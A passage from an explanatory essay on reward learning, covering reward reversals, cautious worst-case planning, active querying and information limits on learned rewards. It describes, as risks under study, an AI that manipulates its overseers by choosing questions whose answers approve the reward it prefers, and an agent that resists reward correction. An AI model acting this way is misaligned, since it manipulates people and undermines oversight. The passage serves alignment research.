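Daniel Filan, the interviewer, argued that such opposites are always available. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. A reward for a high balance fits the data no better than one that switches to preferring a low balance when the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length. After that, the two rewards disagree about everything. Armstrong replied that the system should ignore a reversal unless there is some evidence for it. He compared it to "grue", philosophers' term for things that are green until some date and blue afterwards. He saw no reason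 to take such possibilities seriously for values, since people do not take them seriously in science.

This reply is reasonable for blockchains, but as Armstrong acknowledged, it relies on the system using human judgement to tell an irrelevant change, such as a longer blockchain, from a crucial one, such as people losing consciousness. Brown and Young's agents show that a network can rely on different features from the ones its designer considers important.

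Caution has other drawbacks. In the lava example, the robot takes the detour even if crossing the unfamiliar square is really worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. For the immobile agent, the most cautious policy is to return to its old position and never use its new abilities.

Worst-case planning also depends on what each candidate counts as zero. Suppose the cheese is in cell 1, and the agent must choose a route that is acceptable under both A and B. Adding 1 to the value of every route under one candidate doesn't change how that candidate ranks the routes, but it does change the worst case:

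| | Worst case of walking left | Worst case of walking right |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0 | 0 |
| 1 added to every value under A | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 added to every value under B | 0.9 | 0 |

A harmless constant thus determines which way the agent walks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved this by choosing a common reference point, and found that the average behaviour in training worked best as that point. They suspected this was because their test maps resembled the training maps, and expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

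Asking people avoids these problems if they can answer. One comparison between fetching the cheese from cell 1 and walking to cell 5 would distinguish A from B. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends asking the questions that best separate candidate rewards that fit the data well but are hard to satisfy together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to using their method, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. Envelope sampling is similar in that outputs are chosen for labelling to find errors that optimisation would make common.

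Questions can distinguish only between candidate rewards the system has thought of, and people must be able to judge the answers. Armstrong also describes a less obvious problem. If an AI can predict that one question will produce answers supporting one reward and another will produce answers supporting a very different one, it can choose its own reward by choosing which question to ask, and get people to approve it.

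Developers could label some questions as manipulative and train the AI to avoid similar ones. But these labels are also answers from people, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict and influence them too. Armstrong concludes that people would then have nothing left to teach the AI, because it would already know every answer and know that it could have obtained the opposite answer. It would have to extend the reward using its own judgement, and he suggests adding extra caution at that point.

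Collecting more labels may also not be enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how many bits of information a learned reward contains about the intended one. This number cannot exceed the size of the dataset in bits, and a choice between two clips provides at most one bit. They study a highly capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would require more information than a designer could realistically provide.

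Under these conditions, a less capable agent is safer than a more capable one. A robot with a randomly initialised network for a policy would probably fall over and stay down. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly initialised reward would rearrange the world to do so, and almost any such rearrangement would be bad for people. Marklund and colleagues show that, in this setting, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

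Their argument concerns a reward that stays fixed while a very capable agent optimises it. It does not cover developers who keep correcting the reward, as long as they can notice mistakes and the agent cannot prevent the corrections. Christiano also assumes both conditions when he argues for relying on local accuracy.
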